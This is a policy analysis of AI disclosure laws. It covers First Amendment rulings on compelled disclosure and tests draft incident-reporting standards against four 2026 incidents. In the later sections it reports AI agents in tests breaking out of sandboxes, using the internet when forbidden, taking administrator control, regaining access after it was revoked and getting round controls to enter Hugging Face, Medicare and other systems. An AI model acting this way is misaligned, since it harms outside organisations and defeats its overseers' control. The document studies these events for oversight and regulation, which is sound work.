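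The ruling applied to the required counts as well as the definitions, because companies had to sort the counts into the contested categories. An AI law that required a count of a model's "manipulative" answers would invite the same objection. A count of test runs in which a model contacted a computer outside its permitted list would be much easier to defend. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether California could require platforms to submit their terms of service and describe generally how they enforce them. X's appeal didn't challenge the requirement to post its terms publicly.

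### The climate ruling of November 2026

A third Ninth Circuit case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, is a closer guide to AI test results than either of those. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes the two California climate laws at issue. The first requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions from sources they own or control and from the energy they buy. From 2027 they would also have had to report the emissions of suppliers, customers and others outside their control. The second would have required companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report their climate-related financial risks publicly every two years.

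On 9 November the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to let California collect figures on a company's own emissions and purchased energy, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). The judges treated these figures as factual data relevant to investment and other transactions, and the requirement passed intermediate scrutiny. The requirements to disclose emissions by independent third parties and to publish risk reports likely failed strict scrutiny, because those emissions were too remote from the company's own business and the reports required predictive, subjective and potentially ideological judgements.

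FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit's January 9, 2026 Hearing on SB 261* had anticipated a line between "compelled data and compelled narrative". A developer's test results would mostly count as data. A forecast of how terrorists might use the developer's model has both features that troubled the judges, because it is a prediction and it concerns other people's actions.

The ruling may not last, because the companies could ask for a rehearing and the Supreme Court could take the case. Judge Bennett, who dissented in part, would have blocked the emissions disclosures too, reasoning that emissions figures don't become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. All three Ninth Circuit decisions also concern preliminary relief, so they assess which side is likely to win without finally deciding the constitutional question. Courts in New York and Illinois don't have to follow them.

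### xAI's suit over training data

The first appeal over an AI disclosure law to reach the same court concerns AB 2013, California's requirement to publish summaries of training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI argued, among other things, that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation.

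In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. For example, someone with medical questions might want to know whether a developer trained its model on medical data. He thought intermediate scrutiny fit better than *Zauderer*, which the Supreme Court has rarely used outside misleading advertising.

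He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the summaries. But he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, perhaps by showing that the summaries have little value for important decisions or that the state asked for more than it needed. He found xAI's trade secret claims too general. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without suing.

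xAI appealed. California replied that the law compels "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, took California's side. Its case page, Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), sets out its view that laws giving the public accurate information about commercial products deserve relaxed review.

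At the hearing on 18 November, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). They had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). xAI has a separate suit against Colorado's AI Act, filed in April (Tech Jack Solutions, *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit*, 2026).

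A win for California would be of limited help to risk disclosures, because Judge Bernal's reasoning depends on customers using the information to pick a model, and consumers can rarely use results about severe risks that way. A law requiring such results would have to rely on businesses, insurers and investors, whose decisions are also transactions. The climate ruling accepted investment decisions as a link to commerce. Naming these readers in the statute would therefore help both those who draft it and those who defend it in court.

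The case also won't decide whether the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois are valid, because those laws require quite different information. The free-speech objection to them could come from a developer or from the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force, whose job is to contest state AI laws.

### Securities, drugs and unsafe products

Much of American business law compels disclosure and would be in doubt if the First Amendment made all such requirements suspect. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare AB 2013 to an ingredient label and note that Congress made drug companies disclose side effects and report adverse events after the thalidomide disaster. Carmakers must report safety defects. Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the main risks to their business, which requires some prediction. In 1978 the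 Supreme Court cited the exchange of information about securities as an example of communication that government may regulate without violating the First Amendment.

These comparisons support AI disclosure, but each has a limit. Securities disclosures accompany the sale of shares, so they fit the definition of commercial speech more easily than a report written for safety researchers does. A drug company submits trial results as part of its application for the government's permission to sell a new medicine, while AI developers in the United States generally don't need permission to release a model. *NIFLA* protects warnings that the law has long accepted, and AI test reports are too new to qualify.

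Courts have struck down disclosure rules in these older fields too. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected a securities rule that made some manufacturers declare that their products had "not been found to be" free of minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Congo. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled against California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because regulators and scientists disagreed about whether the chemical causes cancer. In both cases the government made companies repeat a loaded or disputed conclusion. An AI law would have the same weakness if it made developers print "this model could cause a catastrophe." It can avoid this problem by asking for test results in the developer's own words.

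### Five requirements under the tests

A release date is about as factual and uncontroversial as a disclosure can be, and the government can justify requiring it by its uses in investigations and enforcement. A developer's best argument is about burden. A small company could argue that the FRONTIER Act's daily fines are out of proportion to a mistaken date. Courts haven't settled whether *Zauderer* or intermediate scrutiny applies to required factual disclosures outside advertising, but a requirement to disclose a release date should pass either test.

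For **test results**, the government would argue that a score is like an emissions figure because it measures the company's own product. The passage in *NetChoice* about other kinds of risk report also helps the government. The developer would reply that emissions reporting follows established accounting methods but AI testing doesn't, so reporting a result means endorsing a disputed way of measuring danger. It could add that a score from a test run with safeguards off makes the product look more dangerous than it is.

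A drafter can weaken both objections by letting the developer choose its tests and explain their limits. The wording suggested earlier requires the "most demanding" test for each harm, and choosing that test involves some judgement. Requiring every test the developer relied on in its release decision would make the disclosure more purely factual, though longer. No court has decided whether results about dangers to the public, rather than to the buyer, count as commercial speech. If Judge Bennett's view prevailed, they might not.

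The arguments over a **published safety framework** are more evenly matched. The government can say that the framework describes how a company runs its business, much as terms of service do, and that chemical weapons and stolen weights are not political topics like hate speech. A developer can answer that a framework expresses its opinion about which risks are acceptable, a much-debated question. *X Corp.* supports that answer somewhat, because the judges didn't treat the fact that a company already had a policy as decisive. The developer might also argue that a duty to stop its model from giving certain answers makes the developer a censor, as in *NetChoice*.

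That last argument seems weak when the answer is a recipe for a nerve agent, but how far the First Amendment protects AI output is unsettled. The law would be easier to defend if it required companies to disclose what they do at each threshold, but not their views on how serious AI risk is. A requirement to follow the framework regulates conduct, and the government would have to justify it separately. *NetChoice* warns that a state can't protect a speech requirement by bundling it with rules that don't regulate speech.

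Perault's argument is strongest when a law requires a **prediction of future harm**, such as each developer's estimate of the chance that its model will contribute to mass casualties within a year. The climate ruling is close to a direct precedent against such a law. The government could respond by pointing to the risk sections of company filings, which investors have relied on for decades. A court might accept a similar duty for an AI developer that sells shares, but probably not a duty for every developer to inform the general public.

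A minimal standard would lose very little by leaving out predictions, because none of the eight risk disclosures requires one. The disclosure about the release decision comes closest to requiring one, because the developer has to give its reasons. A statute could reduce the problem by requiring the reasons the developer recorded when it approved the release, rather than a new opinion written for the government. After *X Corp.*, a court might still treat those reasons as protected opinion.

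A **confidential incident report** can still be challenged under the First Amendment, even though it covers something that has already happened, the public never sees it, and drug and car companies file comparable reports. *NetChoice* holds that confidentiality doesn't remove First Amendment protection, and it cites a 2021 Supreme Court decision against California's demand for charities' donor lists. Confidentiality may even weaken the government's case in one respect, because a report that no customer or investor can read is harder to describe as commercial speech.

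The government's better argument is that incident reports are a routine part of supervising a dangerous activity, as they are for carmakers. That argument is strongest if officials have the power to investigate and respond to what they read. The definition of an incident also matters, because whether an outsider copied the model's weights is a question of fact, while whether the model's behaviour "materially increased the risk of catastrophe" is a judgement that a company might reasonably dispute.

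### Drafting so that one defeat doesn't sink the law

The constitutional risk is a good reason to word risk disclosures carefully but a weak reason to omit them all, because a court that rejects one field can often remove it and keep the rest. California's emissions law directs courts to do this, and the Ninth Circuit sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the invalid part could be removed.

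Poor drafting can make it harder to keep the rest of a law in force when a court blocks one disclosure. Under California's children's privacy law, companies that had substantially complied with the assessment requirement got 90 days to fix other violations before the Attorney General could sue. The trial judge blocked the whole law because she concluded that the rest couldn't work as intended without the assessments. The appeals court later found that she had overstated the problem, but California had lost time. A drafter can avoid this by putting each disclosure in its own clause and making sure that no penalty, grace period or definition depends on a contested disclosure.

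Even a well-drafted disclosure requirement may take years to take effect if a company challenges it. According to Stempel (2026) in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, Governor Newsom signed both climate laws in 2023, and three years later the state still couldn't enforce the one on financial risks. This gives legislators who want test results soon a practical reason to keep predictions out of the same clause.

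## Testing a draft standard on the incidents of 2026

A drafter can test a standard by taking real events and working out what it would have revealed, to whom, and when. In 2026, AI agents got into other organizations' computer systems several times. Four of those incidents show where the drafts differ:

- From April, Anthropic's models breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July.
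- In May, one of Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems during a test. Confirmation came about 19 September.
- On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents from OpenAI's internal tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

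The four versions of the standard are H.R. 8094, SB 53, the FRONTIER Act as introduced, and a list of identity disclosures alone. SB 53 was already in force, and the comparison assumes that the other three had also taken full effect by April. This assumption favors the two federal bills, because Congress has passed neither.

### How long disclosure took

Under SB 53, in the copy on AGORA, a developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. Under the FRONTIER Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives text, a developer has 72 hours to report to the Under Secretary of Commerce, starting when it learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both texts require the developer to tell the police or a similar authority within 24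 hours. The other two versions don't require incident reports.

Both deadlines run from discovery, so a long gap between an event and its disclosure doesn't prove that a developer would have broken the law. The last two columns of the table show the earliest date each developer could have discovered its incident and still been on time, if its disclosure had been a report to the right office.

| Event | Disclosure | Days from event | Latest discovery date, 15-day rule | Latest discovery date, 72-hour rule |
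|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, from April | 30 July, to the public | 91 to 120 from the first breach, depending on its date in April | 15 July | 27 July |
| Gemini test, May | About 19 September | About 111 to 141 | About 4 September | About 16 September |
| Medicare files, 18 June | 10 September, to the Australian government | 84 | 26 August | 7 September |
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | 21 July, to the public | 10 | 6 July | 18 July |

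If OpenAI had known about the Medicare files on the day its agent opened them, a report made on 10 September would have been 69 days late under the 15-day rule and 81 days late under the 72-hour rule. If it had found out on 8 September, it would have met both deadlines.

An official reading the report might not be able to tell which was true. Both texts require the report to give the date of the incident, but not the date of discovery. A drafter should add the discovery date, because the deadline is hard to enforce without it.

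### When the clock started for Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but didn't identify whose. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July that OpenAI's models were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face therefore learned of OpenAI's probable role nine days after the intrusion began, close to the ten days in the Tom's Hardware headline *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

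Counting from 19 July, the 72-hour rule would have required a report by 22 July and the 15-day rule by 3 August. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly before both deadlines, so with that start date neither rule would have produced information sooner.

But OpenAI's staff had noticed related problems earlier. The table shows when a report would have been due if each problem had counted as a critical safety incident.

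| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent had used the internet when it wasn't allowed to | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | A security alert came from a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | Someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal system | 8 July | 20 July |
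| 19 July | Suspicious activity, which OpenAI linked to Hugging Face the next day | 22 July | 3 August |

A federal report about the 5 July discovery would have been due three days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signs could have prompted an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of the agents' behaviour at the time.

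These dates come from OpenAI, the company that would have had to file the reports. The independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published an analysis of the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). All four dates in the table fall outside that week. An official trying to determine when a legal deadline had started to run would have had little but OpenAI's own account.

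### The definition, clause by clause

The federal FRONTIER Act keeps the four kinds of critical safety incident listed in California's SB 53 but removes the condition of death or injury from two of the clauses. None of the four 2026 events is known to have injured anyone.

| Clause | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Does it cover the four events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them | Only if death or bodily injury results | Always | Not under SB 53; under the FRONTIER Act, only if an agent or intruder reached the weights |
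| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Yes | Yes | Probably not, since none is known to have done harm on a catastrophic scale |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always | Not under SB 53; arguably under the FRONTIER Act |
| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Only outside a test designed to elicit this, and only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The same | Possibly under both, depending on what each model did |

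Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. LawAI was less certain, writing that whether the breach triggered the laws of California, New York and Illinois "seems far from clear".

SB 53's deception clause leaves the most room for argument. OpenAI writes that its agents circumvented controls, but circumventing a control doesn't always involve deception, so an official applying the clause would need to know whether the agents disguised what they were doing. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the two research groups published their detailed accounts, when there was less public evidence on that question.

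The clause's exception for tests covers only an evaluation designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. OpenAI could reply that asking a model to break through security in a test invites it to break through OpenAI's own security too. Even if the exception didn't apply, someone would have to judge whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and experts could reasonably disagree about that.

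How the FRONTIER Act would apply depends on the meaning of "loss of control," which the bill doesn't define. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office only repeats the phrase. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, interprets it as covering any model that breaks out of its sandbox, the isolated environment where a developer tests it. The writer isn't a lawyer and wants Congress to add a clear definition.

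At least one sponsor, Representative Erin Houchin, seems to share that reading. She said in the bill's announcement that the OpenAI escape was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). A court might give her remark some weight, but it is a weak substitute for a definition.

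The other three events fit the phrase less clearly. If Anthropic's staff misconfigured a test so that the model could reach real organizations, the company could say that people made a mistake and the model stayed under control. Google could say the same if its test had let the model out. If an agent opens files it has no right to see but its operator can still stop it, it isn't obvious that anyone has lost control of it. As a result, two honest companies could have nearly identical breaches and only one might report its breach.

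### Tests and unreleased models

These laws generally cover tests and unreleased models. Apart from the exception for deception, neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act excludes an event because it began in a test. Their computing threshold doesn't depend on release either, so OpenAI's unreleased model would count if its training had passed the threshold. Under both, incident reports cover whether the incident involved internal use. The four events fall outside California's loss-of-control clause because of its injury condition.

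The wording of another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, could exclude several of these incidents. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. But a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so either condition could exclude it. The Anthropic and Gemini breaches also began in tests.

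OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### What each version would have revealed

The table combines the definitions, the deadlines and the recipients. "Basic facts" means the answers to Andreessen Horowitz's five questions.

| Event | Identity disclosures only | H.R. 8094 | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
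|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | Basic facts about released models, to the public | Also benchmark scores and a description of incident procedures, to the public | No incident report, unless a model deceived Anthropic | Confidential report within 72 hours, if a misconfigured test counts as loss of control |
| Gemini test | Basic facts, if Google had released the model | The same additions, if Google offered the model to others | No incident report, unless the model deceived Google | Confidential report within 72 hours, if the model's entry counts as loss of control |
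| Medicare files | Basic facts, if OpenAI had released the model | The same additions, if OpenAI offered the model to others | No incident report, unless the agent deceived OpenAI | Confidential report within 72 hours, if opening the files counts as loss of control |
| Hugging Face | Basic facts about GPT-5.6 Sol, and nothing about the unreleased model | The same additions for Sol, and probably nothing about the unreleased model | No incident report, in the state official's view | Confidential report by 22 July, or by 8 July if the earlier discovery counts |

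None of the four versions would have required a developer to disclose any of these incidents to the public or to the organization whose systems its model had entered. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, might have required disclosure in some cases.

H.R. 8094, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closest to informing the public in advance. It would have developers publish "information on adverse incident monitoring and response procedures". After the attack, a critic could have compared OpenAI's published procedures with its decision on 27 June to let the test continue. But a company could describe excellent procedures without disclosing any incident that called for them.

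The FRONTIER Act is the only version that would probably have produced an incident report, and its reports are confidential. Despite what Houchin said, the Hugging Face incident could have stayed hidden from the public if OpenAI had filed on time and not announced it. State attorneys general who opted in would have received a copy. Congress and the President would have received only anonymized totals, with the first such report due by January 2028.

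California's office also doesn't have to give victims the information they need. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it doesn't mention affected companies or foreign governments. Even a prompt report about the Medicare files might never have reached Australia.

### Tracing whose system acted

eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that when Hugging Face announced the attack, it did not know which language model powered the agents, or whether that model was hosted or had downloadable weights. Identity disclosures would not have answered either question. A fact sheet describes a model but leaves no trace in the records of a computer that the model attacks, so Hugging Face would have had nothing to match against the sheets.

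Investigators relying on the release date might reasonably have ruled out any model that wasn't on the market by July, including the one that did most of the damage. In July OpenAI called that model "an even more capable pre-release model", as KQED reported, but the August technical report describes it as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. A law that requires a fact sheet at release would eventually cover a pre-release model, but never a prototype like this one.

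Better contact details wouldn't have helped either. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July, the day of the announcement. Neither company knew then that OpenAI's own agents were responsible. They worked it out on 20 July, when OpenAI asked for help with a security problem that Hugging Face had already dealt with.

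Identity facts become useful once somebody knows the model's name. An Australian official who learns that an agent ran on an OpenAI model needs to know which legal entity to question, and a company whose systems Google's model entered would need a contact who can stop a test still running. The FRONTIER Act would have large developers give the Under Secretary three named contacts, but the public register would omit their contact details. Publishing one staffed emergency address for each developer would cost little.

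Facts that identify the model would probably help most in incident reports, but neither text expressly requires the model's name and version. An official with three reports might therefore not know whether they concerned three models or one. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether internal use was involved. Developers file confidentially through the state's cybersecurity centre, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The federal list is similar, though the Under Secretary could add to it.

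### A trigger based on facts

All four events have something in common that neither definition mentions: a model got into a system belonging to someone else. A drafter could make that the test:

> A developer shall report any event in which its model gained access to another person's computer system without permission, even if the event began in a test, the developer had not released the model, or no one was injured. The report shall name the model and version and give the dates of the event and its discovery. The developer shall promptly notify the system's owner.

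This wording would cover the Hugging Face, Anthropic and Gemini incidents, and the Medicare one if the agent had no permission to open the files. Companies can usually establish whether a model had permission more easily than whether anyone had lost control of it, so two companies with the same breach would be more likely to reach the same answer.

It would also have drawbacks. An agent might accidentally open a page that a small business had forgotten to protect, and a 72-hour report about each such visit would waste time. The law could let developers group minor cases into a monthly list, as long as they notified the owners promptly.

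The standard would still need a separate clause for loss of control. The compromised system that OpenAI's staff discovered on 5 July was the company's own, so a rule about other people's systems wouldn't have required a report.

### What an earlier report might have changed

The dates don't support the claim that a stricter law would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face ended the attack itself, two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI noticed the activity six days after the attack was over. Hugging Face could have learned who was responsible at most a day sooner, and only if OpenAI had been required to notify the victim as well as report what it learned on 19 July.

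The 5 July discovery offers a better chance, though not a strong one. By the time a federal report was due, OpenAI had taken the compromised system offline, revoked the agents' access and told the supplier about the fault. An official reading the report on 8 July could reasonably have concluded that the company had fixed the problem, but that same day the agents got back onto the internet by another route. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary no power to demand documents. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's use only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have been hard to show from one damaged internal system.

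A duty to report might have had more effect inside OpenAI. If someone had been required to explain in writing why the 5 July event was reportable, someone senior might have asked what the agents had been doing since May. But the staff who decided on 27 June that the test could continue might equally have decided there was nothing to report.

Incident reporting can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Both deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so a company that monitors its models poorly will have fewer reports to file. A fall in reported escapes could be a bad sign, as *Congress moves at tech pace* warns, for the same reason that METR would worry about a model with suspiciously few faults. The post recommends learning from aviation, where people who promptly and voluntarily report a near miss almost always avoid discipline. The FRONTIER Act has no such protection for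 developers.

These four incidents are also a biased sample because they are the ones that became public. We can't use them to estimate how many similar breaches went undisclosed, or how many harmless events a broad rule would cover. OpenAI's staff came across three warning signs in about six weeks, so a rule that covered every sandbox escape could bring regulators frequent reports from several companies. Before settling on a definition, a drafter should ask developers for a month's records of ordinary test failures and count how many would have required a report.

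## Deciding whether identity disclosures alone are better than no mandate

A federal law requiring only identity disclosures would be slightly better than no federal law if states could still require more, and worse if they couldn't. California's frontier law already requires developers to disclose a good deal, and New York's and Illinois's laws will too from January 2027. Anyone in the country can read what a company posts to satisfy one state. Congress would either add a short list of disclosures to those state requirements or replace them with it.

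### The case for a short mandate

The main advocate of a short list, a16z, bases its case on the cost to startups. It quotes Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House technology official, who wrote that "paperwork favors the powerful." Size thresholds can also protect startups by exempting them from longer disclosure requirements, but if a short list costs little to comply with, even a small benefit would justify it.

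Five plain facts are also easy to defend under the First Amendment and easy to compare. A reader could put twenty companies' answers in a spreadsheet, which is much harder to do with twenty safety frameworks that are each organized differently.

A longer mandate doesn't always produce more information. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, an essay that the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) republished from Lawfare, points out that xAI complies with California's law by describing its precautions in cursory and general terms. Supporters of a short list can fairly ask what readers gain from such descriptions. Bullock proposes letting a federal agency set a minimum quality for these documents. Even a thin framework contains a promise that critics can hold the company to, which a list of languages does not.

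a16z would leave severe risks to a federal testing office. A government laboratory could test every company's models in the same way and would have no product to sell. But the office would need access to the models, which a16z's plan doesn't guarantee. By summer 2026 the White House had issued an order calling for a program, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' hacking abilities before release, and companies could choose whether to take part.

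On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock writes that the government was apparently caught by surprise and had to rely on powers not designed for AI. Officials needed to know how well Fable 5's safeguards worked. They already knew who had made it, and knowing its languages and licence wouldn't have helped them. Government testing and developers' risk disclosures support each other, because testers can use a developer's results to decide what to check.

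A supporter could add that Congress could later extend a short mandate's legal duty and its register of developers, though Congress would have to add the register itself because neither of a16z's lists requires companies to file anything with an agency. Extension is possible, since Illinois adopted California's template and added yearly audits within a year of California's enactment. Legislators can also shrink a mandate. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on notices, which the privacy group EPIC said removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

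### The case against it

Critics have mostly objected to longer federal bills or to disclosure laws in general, but several of their objections apply more strongly to a short list of disclosures.

The most basic problem is that identity disclosures don't show which models are more dangerous. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would have nearly identical fact sheets, although Anthropic lets the public use only one of them. a16z could reply that it designed the list for consumers. That would be a good defence of a consumer label, but not of a law that Congress passes as its answer to AI risk.

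The list would also mostly repeat what large developers already publish, which suggests little benefit but doesn't imply harm. A legal duty would at least stop a company from deleting the facts or leaving them out of its next release.

A mandate limited to identity disclosures could do harm by falsely reassuring people. Someone who sees a federally required form might assume that an official has checked the product. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested whether AI fact sheets have this effect. Congress could reduce the risk by adding one line to the form that links to the developer's published safety tests or states that there are none.

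The objection with the largest stakes is that a weak law could use up the political opportunity for a stronger one. Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn that disclosure mandates crowd out better regulation, and Bullock has a similar worry about AI. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a federal law that blocks state laws could lock in the rules of 2026 while models become more capable. Bullock was writing about a draft with audits, incident reports and minimum standards for safety frameworks, and locking in a list of five questions would be much worse.

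Recent history only partly supports this fear. Demand for regulation continued after California passed its law: New York and Illinois followed it, and federal drafters copied parts of its text. Public pressure is also strong. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If Congress passed a fact sheet requirement in 2027, it might well return to the subject after the next serious incident.

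The worry is much stronger when the short list comes with preemption of state AI laws. Many technology companies want Congress to override those laws, so legislators can demand a lot in return. Bullock describes the June 2026 discussion draft as such a trade. Representative Jay Obernolte, who had once supported replacing state AI laws with essentially nothing, accepted audits and incident reports, while Representative Lori Trahan accepted broad preemption. If Congress granted preemption in return for only the five answers on the short list, supporters of risk disclosure would have little left to offer industry next time.

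### Whether any disclosure is enough

Some politicians and AI executives think that even full risk disclosure would be inadequate. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers a ban infeasible and undesirable, but on 30 November he outlined legislation that would go far beyond disclosure:

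- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent safety tests, with government power to block a model that fails;
- outside evaluators with access like an employee's;
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further;
- possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor.

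Disclosure has little effect unless somebody can act on it. A developer could truthfully report that its model helps people make weapons and then release it anyway. Bullock found this gap in the June draft, under which auditors could criticize a company's precautions but the company might not have to do anything in response.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which followed in July, would partly close the gap. The text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final order 90, though the Secretary could renew the final order after making a new finding. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million per violation per day.

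Powers like these depend on risk information. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order, and identity disclosures would supply none. People who want binding limits therefore have good reason to want risk disclosures too, as long as Congress doesn't treat disclosure as a substitute for the limits.

Developers' reports may also become less informative as models improve. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. If she is right, even honest developers will understand less of what they report.

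A short list would leave the government further from being able to act on a dangerous model than risk disclosures would, but that doesn't make the list worse than no mandate.

### The four combinations

Whether a federal list helps depends on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling for state laws. The table compares four possible federal laws with existing state laws. "Short list" means a16z's five questions, and "risk disclosures" means the eight items identified earlier. The ceiling, like the July bill, would stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

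| Federal law | What it would add | What existing state law would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Short list as a floor | Two facts about each frontier model (the end of its training data and its input types), and all five answers for some smaller base models | Nothing |
| Short list as a ceiling | The same | Its partial coverage of all eight risk disclosures, and Illinois's yearly audits |
| Risk disclosures as a floor | All eight in full, including four facts that no current text expressly requires | Nothing of value, since only weaker duplicates would give way |
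| Risk disclosures as a ceiling | The same | The state versions of the eight, which the federal versions would replace; Illinois's audits, unless the federal law had its own; and the power to go further |

If the national standard required only a short list and barred states from requiring more, it would replace the eight risk disclosures that states now partly require with two minor facts about each frontier model. A researcher who now reads a company's safety framework to see what the company promised might find next year that the company had taken it down.

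Employees would probably keep some protection even then. California's whistleblower rules aren't about a developer's own disclosures, outside audits or incident reports, so a ceiling limited to those subjects shouldn't affect them. But if the state's disclosure rules had no force, employees could no longer report breaches of them.

A federal law that requires risk disclosures and bars states from requiring more is harder to judge. It could be stronger than the state laws it replaced, with fuller reports and bigger fines. The June draft would have allowed penalties of $1 million per violation per day, while the states cap liability at $1 million to $3 million per incident, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The main loss would come later, when a danger appeared that Congress had not foreseen and only Congress could respond.

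A federal ceiling on state requirements can also be as narrow as the disclosure list it accompanies. If companies worry only that fifty states might each require a different fact sheet, Congress could bar states from requiring other identity disclosures and leave their risk laws in place. Companies would then have a single form, with almost no loss of safety.

a16z's roadmap appears to want more than that, because it would give Congress the lead in regulating model development. The three states' frontier laws regulate developers, so a statute based on that division would probably override them. The roadmap doesn't include a preemption clause, however, and a16z could support one narrow enough to spare those laws.

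### Federal action from December 2025 to December 2026

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast, it set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would forbid conflicting state laws (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order didn't cancel any, and California's frontier AI law took effect three weeks later.

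On 20 March 2026 the White House gave Congress a framework setting out what it wanted in an AI statute. The framework described AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states shouldn't regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers, make zoning decisions, and set rules for their own use of AI. The framework also opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules. Without one, Congress would have found it hard to keep detailed risk disclosures up to date unless it gave the job to an existing agency.

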